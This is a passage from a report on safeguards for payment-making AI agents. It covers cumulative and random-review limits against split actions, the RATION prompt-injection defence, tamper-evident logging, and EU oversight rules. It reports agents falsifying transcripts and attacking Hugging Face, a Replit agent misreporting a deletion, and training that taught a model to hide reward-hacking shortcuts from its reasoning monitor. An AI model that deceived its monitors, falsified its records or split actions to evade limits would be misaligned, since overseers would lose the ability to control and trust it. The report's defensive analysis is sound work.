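The law against structuring works partly because people fear prison. An agent has no such fear, but the company doesn't need to prove what the agent intended. Intent mattered in Ratzlaf's case because the government wanted to punish him. A company that only wants to stop a loss can hold the fifth payment an agent makes to one supplier in an afternoon without deciding whether the agent split a large payment on purpose, followed a forged instruction or received five invoices.

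Timing is probably the most important difference. Cash reports and suspicious activity reports usually reach the authorities after the money has moved. That suits investigators, who can build a case over months and sometimes seize the proceeds. It helps the invoice company much less, because the company may never recover €48,000 from a stranger's account. The European check and Citigroup's hard blocks are better models for the company's high-stakes actions than the American reports, which are closer to its log of routine actions.

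Banks must also keep their suspicions secret, whereas Claude Code tells an agent why it blocked an action. That explanation could show a hijacked agent which limit to stay under. Commonwealth Bank gave customers it suspected 30 days' notice that it would close their accounts, and some of them made further suspicious transactions in that time. A company can withdraw an agent's access to payments immediately and investigate afterwards.

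## What stops a large action from being split into small ones?

Suppose the invoice company requires a person to approve every payment above €2,000. An agent could still spend €20,000 without approval by making twenty payments of €1,000. Any threshold that applies to each action separately has this fault, whether it limits euros, deleted files or the recipients of an email.

An agent can split a large action without bad intent, because agents routinely divide work into steps. The invoice agent may pay a €20,000 bill in twenty parts because the supplier sent twenty invoices. An agent that clears out a folder may delete 3,000 files one by one. A badly worded refusal can also encourage splitting. If the agent learns only that payments may not exceed €2,000, ten smaller payments look like a way to comply. The refusal should make clear that the bill needs approval however the agent pays it.

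Sometimes actions are harmful only in combination. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that prompts an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission to restart it, and no single restart matters, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

### What people do just below a limit

Public procurement offers good evidence that review thresholds change behaviour, because many governments publish the value of each contract and the limit above which stricter rules apply. In Colombia, public bodies can make small purchases through a quick procedure with a five-day invitation to bidders. The limit depends on the body's budget and the minimum wage, so it changes every January, by between 3.5% and 23%. These changes help researchers distinguish purchases priced to stay below the limit from those simply priced at a round number.

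Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, compared the number of purchases just below each body's limit with the number predicted by a smooth curve through the rest of the data. In the last 5% below the small-purchase limit, they found 7.2 times as many purchases as predicted, an excess of 49,631 between 2015 and 2026. The excess disappeared when they used the previous year's limit instead. They found another 3,157 excess contracts below a higher limit, above which many contracts need an open tender. Consulting contracts, to which that limit doesn't apply, showed no excess.

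A buyer can get below a limit by trimming a purchase, splitting it, or moving it into the quick procedure from another route. To test for splitting, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for other purchases of the same type of product by the same body within 45 days. Purchases just below the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to have such a match. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier (by 0.6 percentage points, on a base of 2%). Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the clustering just below the limit, although the test would miss parts that a buyer had labelled as different products or spread over several months.

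Clustering just below the limit is also a poor sign of splitting, because a purchase divided into many parts may include no payment near the limit. An alert for payments just below €2,000 would miss all twenty of the €1,000 payments.

Colombian law lets a buyer enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46.2% of the contracts priced to stay below the tender limit ended up above it. An order that an agent places can grow in the same way, so any total should include later changes to the order.

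The number of contracts just below a new limit can rise quickly. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) studied district engineering offices in the Philippines, some of which gained authority over projects of up to 150 million pesos in late 2022. Before that, between 2 and 20 contracts a year had budgets within the 5% below that amount. There were 91 in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 404 in 2025, although the 2025 data end in October. Part of this increase can be explained without manipulation, because the offices could now handle projects that had previously gone to a higher authority. The Colombian study is more convincing because its comparison doesn't depend on such a change.

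Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found similar clustering after a Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was a firm that can hide its owners tripled.

The inspector general's office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) reviewed 76 card payments at the department's New Jersey health system and judged 64 of them to be parts of improperly split purchases. The payments involved 19 cardholders in six services. The office estimated that staff had made about 4,750 such purchases, worth $8.9 million, in a year and a half.

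All of these buyers were people who could know the rule and had something to gain from avoiding it. Their behaviour is a reason to expect trouble from a fixed limit, but a company can't infer from it how often its agents will split actions.

### Limits on totals

A cumulative limit caps the total of many actions over a period or a task. If the invoice company allows €5,000 per supplier per day, the agent can make five payments of €1,000 to one supplier, and the gate holds the sixth. In general, the gate holds a new payment x if

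S + x > L

where S is the total already paid in the period and L is the limit.

| What the limit counts | Example | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €5,000 per supplier per day | Many medium payments to one supplier | The same sum spread over several suppliers |
| Number of actions | 10 payments per supplier per week | Many tiny payments | A few payments just below the approval threshold |
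| Recipients | 3 new bank accounts per day | Money spread over many strangers' accounts | Repeated payments to one account |
| Task | €20,000 per request from a user | A bill that several agents pay in parts | Work spread over several requests |

A broad limit is hard to get around but has to be loose. If the company normally pays €56,000 a day in routine invoices, a daily limit for all suppliers together might have to be €80,000, and an extra €20,000 could go unnoticed on an ordinary day. A limit for each supplier can be much tighter but doesn't catch money spread over many suppliers, so it makes sense to use both.

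The gate should add each new payment to the total before comparing that total with the limit. The European rule for online payments, in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, compares its €100 limit with the total of the customer's previous payments only. As worded, a customer who has spent exactly €100 can make one more payment of €30 without the full check.

It should also set the money aside at that moment. Otherwise, two agents could both see that a supplier has received €4,000 today and each pay another €1,000, bringing the total to €6,000.

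The European total resets to zero after each full check. That is reasonable when the check establishes who is paying, but approval of one payment is no evidence about earlier ones. If the agent has paid a supplier €4,800 without review and a person then approves a payment of €2,500, the company should leave the approved payment out of the total and keep counting the €4,800. Resetting the total would give the agent a new allowance even though no one had reviewed the earlier payments.

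Users can also set a limit themselves. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents, users who won't be present to approve the final purchase approve constraints in advance, such as a budget and which cards or accounts the agent may use. Each budget covers one authorisation. If a user grants five authorisations of €1,000 each, somebody still has to decide whether €5,000 in total is acceptable.

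### How far back should a limit look?

A daily limit of €5,000 that resets at midnight allows €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. A rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours, prevents this.

People respond to dates as well as amounts. Colombia bans most direct contracts, which buyers award without competition, for about four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the number of these contracts fell by 95% during the ban compared with other years, and rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban began.

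The window should be at least as long as it takes to notice a mistake. With a limit of €5,000 per supplier per day, up to €150,000 can go to one supplier in 30 days without the gate holding any payment. If a supplier typically takes a month to complain about missing money, the daily limit does little to protect the company from a wrong account number. Adding a limit of €15,000 per month would cut the possible loss by 90%.

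A drawback of long windows is that legitimate payments can use up most of the limit. A supplier that sends €14,000 of small invoices every month would come close to the limit every month. The company could base each supplier's limit on what it usually pays that supplier, but that limit should not rise automatically with recent payments, or a slow increase in payments would raise it too.

### Which actions belong together?

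The US National Archives (NARA) gives staff cards with a limit on each purchase. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes two payments, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, that one employee made to the same merchant a minute apart. The merchant had invoiced the two amounts together for one truck shipment from two places in Los Angeles. The total of $5,794.71 was above the employee's $5,000 limit.

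A rule that adds up payments to the same merchant on the same day would have caught this case, whether the split was deliberate or there happened to be one charge for each pickup address.

The parts of a split action are harder to link when they have less in common. In EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a European bank asked the regulator whether the limits on small payments apply to a whole account or to each person who can use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together. If two people share an account and each has a separate €100 allowance, the account has twice the intended exposure.

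With agents, a large action can also be split across sessions, supplier records or helper agents. The invoice company should keep its totals in software outside the agent, so that a new session doesn't reset them. It should identify recipients by bank account as well as by name, since two supplier records may contain the same account number. When helper agents share a task, dividing the allowance among the agents is a simple way to keep one total. If the main agent has €5,000 left and gives each of three helpers €1,000, it keeps €2,000, and the four together can't spend more than €5,000.

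Claude Code's automated reviewer groups actions by their effect instead of adding them up. It judges a chain of commands, or a script and the command that runs it, as one action, so splitting a dangerous operation into steps should not make it look harmless.

Anthropic says that if the reviewer finds a problem when it looks back over a helper agent's actions, Claude Code adds a warning to the helper's results and passes them to the main agent. The warning may stop the main agent from building on bad work, but it can't reverse what the helper has already done. So for payments, the total has to be checked before each payment is made.

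### Honest work that looks like splitting

Every rule that links actions will also link some unrelated ones. In its *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024), the Veterans Affairs (VA) inspector general found 12,144 cases where one employee spent more than $10,000 on one card in one day. These cases contained more than 47,000 of the program's 6.5 million payments, or 0.73% of all payments and 3.43% of the money.

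That comes to about 49 cases per working day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person eight hours a day. The auditors didn't examine the individual cases, so nobody knows how many were real splits. The rule ignored the merchant, so it included employees who bought unrelated things from several suppliers in one day. It would have missed a purchase split over two days or between two colleagues.

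The invoice agent would trigger similar false alarms. Suppose a supplier sends twelve genuine invoices of €600 at the end of the month. The ninth brings the day's total to €5,400, so the gate holds it. If the company then sends a clerk a separate request for each of the last four invoices, the clerk learns to click "approve" without checking.

It would be better to ask the clerk once. The gate could show all twelve invoices as one payment of €7,200, next to the amount the company usually pays this supplier in a month. The clerk then judges the total, which is what triggered the request. If a person has already approved a purchase order for €7,200, the company can count the invoices against that order and hold a payment only if it would take the total over €7,200.

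### RATION: limits based on past behaviour

RATION, the system that Du and colleagues published in October 2026, applies cumulative limits to agents in general. It takes some limits from the user's request. Before the agent starts, a language model turns phrases in the request, such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "no more than three emails", into rules for particular tools. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against these rules and blocks any call that breaks one.

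Most requests give little indication of how much activity is normal, so RATION gets other limits from past runs. It sorts earlier requests into categories by the user's goal. For each category, it records which tools the agent used, how many tool calls the agent made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted an outsider, and how many tokens the agent used. It blocks any tool outside the category's usual list. For each of the three counts, it sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

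If future runs resemble past ones, about one honest run in 20 will exceed any given threshold, so RATION does not treat these thresholds as hard caps. When a call would exceed one, RATION holds the call, raises the threshold by half, and tells the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether it needs the action. If the agent proposes the same call again and no other rule forbids it, the call can go ahead.

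A threshold of 20 calls rises to 30 after one intervention, 45 after two and about 101 after four. These interventions work as reminders to an agent that is still trying to do what the user asked. If the agent isn't trying to do that, the company would need to send the held call to a person, as Du and colleagues suggest for systems with a user present.

RATION made attacks less successful on four benchmarks that use hidden instructions to try to redirect an agent. On the hardest, DTap, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it was between 46.8% and 62.5% without RATION and at most 1.4% with it. The agents still finished about as many of their tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed tools from the agent reduced successful attacks on DTap further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1%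 with RATION.

Du and colleagues switched on the parts of RATION one at a time to see which ones mattered. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Controls in use | AgentDyn benchmark | DTap, telecoms tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
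| Also the thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The cumulative controls are the user's limits on totals and the thresholds from past runs. They accounted for much of the protection on AgentDyn but little on the telecoms tasks, where the thresholds prevented no further attacks. The order of the controls also affects the figures, since each control can stop only the attacks that earlier ones let through. On AgentDyn, adding the thresholds seems to have reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, which fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

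These tests concern prompt injection, not deliberate splitting. An agent that follows hidden instructions as well as its normal task tends to make more calls than usual, which is what the thresholds check for. Raising the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest past value changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, perhaps because most attacks that the thresholds could catch went well past them. Someone who split an action on purpose would try to stay below the thresholds.

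A second experiment by Du and colleagues is closer to accidental splitting. They gave agents a web address that didn't work. In 83.3% of runs without a defence, the agent went on to probe parts of the site that the user hadn't asked about. RATION prevented this completely, while the best of the other defences reduced it to 25%. Trying one more address is reasonable, but the agents kept trying for too long. This was a single scenario, though, and a similar one with a different error produced few unsafe runs even without a defence.

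RATION's thresholds would need changes before they could protect the invoice company. They are measured in calls and tokens, not euros. Twenty extra payments would stand out in a task that normally needs three, but not in a run that normally makes 90 changes a day. A request such as "pay this week's invoices" also doesn't limit the total, so the company would have to set a limit itself.

### A sampling rule that splitting cannot beat

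Even well-chosen limits let through payments just below them. Random review has no such cutoff, and the company can set the chance of review for each payment size so that splitting a payment doesn't change how likely someone is to review any of it.

Let p(x) be the chance that the company reviews a payment of €x, and let g(x) = 1 − p(x) be the chance that it doesn't. If an agent splits a payment of x + y into two, and the company decides separately about each, the chance that both escape review is g(x) × g(y). Splitting makes no difference if this equals the chance that the whole payment would have escaped:

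g(x + y) = g(x) × g(y)

The only continuous functions that turn sums into products in this way, apart from one that is always zero, are exponentials. Since larger payments should be less likely to escape, g(x) must be e^(−λx) for some positive number λ, which gives

p(x) = 1 − e^(−λx)

With λ = 1/10,000, a payment of €20,000 has a review chance of 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%. If it is split into twenty payments of €1,000, each has a review chance of only 9.5%. But the chance that none is reviewed is (e^(−0.1))^20 = e^(−2), so the chance of at least one review is still 86.5%. Splitting the money into 200 payments of €100, or into unequal payments, gives the same result.

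Simpler rules don't have this property.

| Rule | One payment of €20,000 | Twenty payments of €1,000 (at least one review) |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything above €2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Review one payment in ten at random | 10% | 87.8% |
| Review with a chance of x/10,000, up to 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Review with a chance of 1 − e^(−x/10,000) | 86.5% | 86.5% |

For small payments, the rule produces about one review for every 1/λ euros paid, so the workload depends on λ. If the agent makes 80 routine payments a day averaging €700, λ = 1/10,000 leads to five or six reviews a day. The company can choose λ by deciding how likely a review should be for a loss of a given size. For example, a 95% chance of at least one review across payments totalling €20,000 requires λ to be about 3/20,000, or one review for every €6,700.

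Auditors use a close relative of this rule, monetary unit sampling. They treat a company's accounts as one long line of euros, select some of them, and examine the invoice each selected euro belongs to. A €20,000 invoice contains twenty times as many euros as a €1,000 invoice, so it is much more likely to contain a selected one. If the selected euros fall at random, at an average rate of λ per euro, the chance that none falls within x euros is exactly e^(−λx). Splitting an invoice into smaller ones doesn't change which euros are selected, so it doesn't lower the chance that at least one of the smaller invoices is examined.

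In practice, auditors often select at a fixed interval, such as every 10,000th euro after a random start. They are then certain to examine any invoice of €10,000 or more. Twenty invoices of €1,000 are certain to include a selected euro if they are next to each other in the list, but not if other invoices separate them.

The company has to make the random choice in software that the agent can't read or influence. If the agent withdraws a payment and submits it again, the original choice should still apply. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a review just by retrying, whether or not it meant to.

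### Where the sampling rule falls short

A €20,000 payment with an 86.5% chance of review still has a 13.5% chance of going unreviewed. That is too high when a review costs only about €2, so large payments still need an approval gate. Combining the gate with chance-based review makes splitting somewhat advantageous again, because the parts might avoid the review that a single large payment would certainly face. The cumulative limits reduce that advantage by holding the parts once their total is large enough.

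Splitting also affects how much money leaves before anyone reviews a payment. Suppose a reviewer always recognises a bad payment and stops everything that follows. With one payment of €20,000, the average loss is 13.5% of that, or about €2,700. With twenty payments one after the other, several have usually gone out before the first review, and the average loss is about €8,200. The company can remove this difference by collecting routine payments during the day, choosing which to review, and sending the money only after the reviews. Most suppliers won't mind waiting until the evening, but an agent whose next step depends on each payment would have to wait too.

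Reviewing one part may not reveal the problem if that part seems harmless. A reviewer who sees a single €1,000 invoice from a familiar supplier has little reason to object. If reviewers recognised the problem in only 5% of the parts they saw, the chance of catching the twenty payments would be about 9%, not 86.5%. When one part is selected, the reviewer should therefore see all recent payments to the same supplier or bank account, along with everything else from the same task. If reviewers who see the full set recognise the problem 80% of the time, the chance of catching the payments rises to 69%.

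The rule also needs an amount for every action. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, so its chance of review would be zero. The company could enter the amount it expects to pay the supplier before anyone noticed a mistake. If that is €48,000, the chance of review is 99.2%, although a change this serious should go through an approval gate anyway.

Some kinds of harm can't be measured by a running total, because the harm from several actions together isn't the sum of the harm each would do alone. Half of a password is nearly worthless to a thief until the second half completes it. Sending the same customer list to the same person twice does little more harm than sending it once. A count of messages or characters would get both cases wrong. The harm depends on what the recipient would know after the next message, and the gate can judge that only if it tracks what the agent has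 already sent and to whom.

Access builds up in a similar way. Permission to create a user account and permission to change an account's role may each be harmless, but an agent with both can create an administrator. Du and colleagues acknowledge that harms that can't be added together, and rules that connect several tools, need controls designed for the particular application. For access, the company's gate can list everything the agent would be able to do after a change, and grade that list instead of the change.

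## What should be recorded at each tier, and how far can the record be trusted?

A gate needs a record of an agent's actions to total the agent's payments or track what the agent has sent and to whom. If a payment is missing from the record, the total will be too low, and the gate may allow a later payment that takes the true total over the limit. Logging assurance is how much reason there is to believe that a record is complete, unaltered and correctly attributed.

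### The parts of logging assurance

| Part | How it can fail for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A payment leaves the bank, but the log has no entry for it |
| Protection from change | Someone edits an old entry to replace an account number |
| Attribution | The agent shares a login with a clerk, so nobody can tell which of them changed a supplier's record |
| Timing | The log doesn't show whether the approval came before the payment |
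| Context | The log shows a payment of €48,000 but not the email that led to it |

A log can be free of tampering and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering, but it contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Giving each agent its own account would remove that doubt.

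Another email in the case was recorded as approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15. The two times come from different computers, so if one clock were five seconds off, the email could have been delivered before it was approved. Software can avoid relying on clocks by refusing to send anything without an approval and recording which approval it used.

The approval also has to cover the action's important details. For a third email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. Similarly, a "payment approved" entry is of little use to the invoice company unless it includes the amount and account number the clerk approved.

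Draft standards don't yet require all of this. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident records. Its minimum list of fields includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. That month, an international standard for AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970) was at the final-draft stage, and a European one (prEN 18229-1) was awaiting approval.

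### Who wrote the record?

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence. Replit's coding agent, for example, wrongly said that the database it had deleted could not be restored. Agents may also falsify records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

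It is better for the harness, the software that runs the model, to write the record, because the agent usually can't edit what the harness writes. But the harness can still leave things out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs, and nothing in those records showed that they were missing.

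Logs from the tool that the agent calls are better still, because a mail gateway or accounting system records what reached it even if the agent bypassed the harness. However, the same company may run both the tool and the harness, and an administrator could alter both logs.

Records from an outside party, such as a bank, are the most trustworthy because neither the agent nor the company can edit them. But a bank statement shows only that money moved, not why, and it doesn't show changes to a supplier's bank details. The most independent parties usually see the least, so the company needs several records it can compare.

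### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a log entry of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

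As a toy example, suppose the log contains three payments, and each payment's fingerprint is the last three digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + amount), starting from zero. Someone later changes the second payment from €1,450 to €1,950.

| Entry | Original calculation | Fingerprint | Calculation after the change | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: €912 | 7 × 0 + 912 = 912 | 912 | Same | 912 |
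| 2: €1,450 | 7 × 912 + 1,450 = 7,834 | 834 | 7 × 912 + 1,950 = 8,334 | 334 |
| 3: €683 | 7 × 834 + 683 = 6,521 | 521 | 7 × 334 + 683 = 3,021 | 021 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain finds that the second entry should now have the fingerprint 334, but the log still contains 834. If the forger corrects that too, the third fingerprint no longer matches. A forger could easily get around the toy rule, since €2,450 would also give 834. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a different entry with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

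A forger who can write to the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in 021 instead of 521. The forger could also delete the third entry, leaving a valid chain that ends in 834. Only someone who kept the original 521 can detect either change, so the company has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't write.

That could be cloud storage where files can't be overwritten, which *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, suggests. This protects the record from the agent, but perhaps not from the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same organisation runs the log, others still have to trust that organisation. If the company might need to convince an insurer or a supplier, it should send the fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing about the payments, to an outside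 party.

How often to lodge fingerprints depends on the stakes. If the company lodges one a day, an intruder could rewrite everything recorded since the last one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests lodging one after every privileged action when the risk is high, and at the end of each mission when it is low. The invoice agent takes only ten grave actions a day, so the company could easily lodge a fingerprint for each.

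Hash chains can't show that every event was recorded or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 chains passed their own check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

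### Checking the record against another one

Careful reading is a poor way to check a log's accuracy. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or fabricated one item in each of 115 records, then asked three models and a panel of people whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
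| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it tended to call any record altered. Claude noticed large changes about as often as small ones.

An automatic comparison with a separate ledger did much better. The ledger sat outside the harness and recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The comparison treated anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. On 84 new runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms, although it found real gaps in 15 of SWE-agent's unaltered records.

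In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers expanded its list of harmless differences to ignore. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the method should also work for payments, because a bank statement is already a separate record.

The ledger has to record effects as well as messages. In one experiment, researchers made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The message log then contained the same false result. The process log showed the failure in all 11 cases because it included the failed test program's exit code.

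How much evidence a company needs also depends on whether it wants to support a claim or disprove it. It can disprove "a person approves every payment above €2,000" by finding one such payment with no approval in a complete approval log. To support the claim, it needs an independent record that would show every such payment, and a matching approval for each one.

### What to record for the invoice agent

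| Actions | What to record | If logging fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and looking up | Time, task, tool, and the name and version of each file, but not its contents | Work continues, and entries wait in a queue |
| Routine changes and payments | Also the full arguments, the result, the old value of anything changed, and the invoice or request behind it | Work continues for a few minutes, then stops |
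| Large payments and new bank details | Also what the approver saw, who decided, when and why | The agent can't act until logging works again |

Even the brief log must identify which file the agent read, because with an entry of only "file read", the gate can't determine whether to raise the grade of the agent's next email.

For a payment of €48,000, the gate records the supplier, account number, amount and invoice, then saves everything the approver will see. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends storing this material before notifying the approver, and logging the approver's identity, the decision and the times of the request and response. A short reason, such as "called the supplier on the old number", later shows whether the approver made the necessary check.

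The gate then submits the latest fingerprint and releases the payment only if the storage service confirms that it has the record. The gate adds the bank's reply to the log afterwards. If the software crashes in between, the log contains an intended payment with no result. The company then has to ask the bank what happened before the agent tries again, or it might pay twice.

Refusing to act when a check fails is technically simple. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tested a gate in 200 cases where authorisation timed out or an operator had switched the system off, and it refused or postponed the action every time. But a full disk can then stop the company's payments, and an attacker might fill it for that reason. That risk is acceptable for ten payments a day but would be a nuisance for 900 lookups.

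The last step is to match the log against the bank statement. Every payment on the statement needs a log entry and, if it is large, an approval for the same amount and account. Every successful payment in the log also needs to appear on the statement. A shared reference number makes this much easier than matching by amount and time.

Matching records can't show whether a payment was right. If a forged letter leads the agent to pay the wrong account and a clerk approves it, the log, the approval and the statement will all match. Changes to bank details need a different outside check, such as a confirmation sent to the supplier's old contact address.

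### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is another account by the agent and may not give the actual reason for the action, because a model can act on something it never writes down.

Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, that penalised shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) that the model mentioned in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of actual shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

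If the 26% means that 100 shortcuts became 126, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is one small run, but *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, recounts an earlier OpenAI finding that models under enough training pressure learn to hide their intent.

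Written reasoning is still worth keeping for grave actions, because it can give investigators leads. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face often openly discussed in their reasoning how to mislead the automated scorer. A stated plan to do harm is good reason to investigate, but the lack of one does little to show that an agent meant no harm. An agent's explanation for a payment, however plausible, should never be accepted in place of the invoice.

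### What logs can and cannot settle

Even an accurate log covers only what happened under the rules in force at the time. In the AGENT-RISK study by Zhao and colleagues, no gate had refused a command in the logged sessions, so the log couldn't show whether either of the two new gates was safe enough to meet the researchers' limit of harm in at most 25% of sessions.

| | Harm the log alone allows for | Harm in live tests |
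|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 16.5% |

Both ranges include 25%. After a refusal, the agent tries something else, and a log without refusals can't show what that would be. Collecting more sessions of the same kind wouldn't help.

Logs can be even less useful after the model changes. When the researchers gave a new model the inputs from 99 recorded sessions, it didn't reproduce any session from start to finish, so they couldn't draw definite conclusions about the new model from the old outcomes.

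Some questions can be answered precisely only if the log includes a particular field. For a gate that ends the session when it detects danger, the upper limit on harm was 6.4% with a log that recorded when each harm occurred. Without that field, the limit rose to 15.9%, because the harm might have happened before the gate ended the session. The invoice company should therefore record the result of each payment separately, not just whether the whole task went wrong.

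Recording permissions in a fixed format also helps. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider put down a deposit, from which users are paid if the log shows that the agent broke a stated rule. Software found a violation in 63.6% of the sessions that contained one. After the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record details such as consent explicitly, that figure rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

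The gain came entirely from simulated customer service, where detection rose from 18% to 60%. Customers there had originally consented in ordinary conversation, which simple rules couldn't interpret. Models labeled what counted as a violation, but their labels matched those of human reviewers in 27 of 30 sampled sessions from that test.

### Storage, privacy and unread records

Storing these records costs little at this scale. Suppose a brief entry takes 500 bytes, a full one 50 kilobytes, and the record of a grave action, with all its documents, 5 megabytes. The agent's 1,000 daily actions then need about 55 megabytes, or 14 gigabytes in a working year. An outside ledger adds to this. In Dai and colleagues' main test, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though they say 1.08 times would have been enough.

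Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. Hua and colleagues' system added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call, even when it sent the user a signed fingerprint after every record. Posting fingerprints on a public blockchain cost less than one cent per session.

Privacy is a better reason to record less. A log that includes the contents of every file holds a second copy of the payroll file, possibly with weaker protection than the original. The company should store each file's name and version instead of its contents, and limit who can open the full records of grave actions.

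Deleting personal data would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the contents, so it can erase the encrypted contents after a set period and the chain still passes its check. Anyone with the fingerprint of something short, such as a salary, could work out the original by calculating the fingerprints of all plausible salaries and looking for a match. Adding a secret random number to the contents before calculating the fingerprint, and erasing that number along with the contents, prevents this.

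A record that nobody uses takes resources to keep and has little benefit until something goes wrong. Software can match every payment to the bank statement each morning, but a person has to investigate the mismatches. If half of them are payments that the bank posted a day late, staff will soon stop checking them. The matching rules should therefore allow for known delays.

The company can also test whether the arrangement works. Zhao proposes planting known violations, deleting some of the records that show them and re-signing the shortened log, although nobody has yet tested the method this way. The invoice company could try this on a copy of last month's log by removing one payment and recalculating the chain. The lodged fingerprint and the bank statement should each reveal the gap.

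## What do laws and official guidance require?

The invoice company has so far chosen its own tiers, limits and records, and the law leaves that choice open for most AI agents. The European Union has binding rules on human oversight and logging, but they cover only AI systems with certain uses, and none applies before December 2027. Non-binding guidance from Singapore and from several countries' cybersecurity agencies comes closer to grading individual actions.

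### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or if its use is on a list. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. The three most relevant provisions, whose current text the European Commission publishes, are Article 12 on records, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers.

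Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. OpenClaw, which Summer Yue couldn't stop from her phone, might have failed the requirement for a safe halt if it had been a high-risk system.

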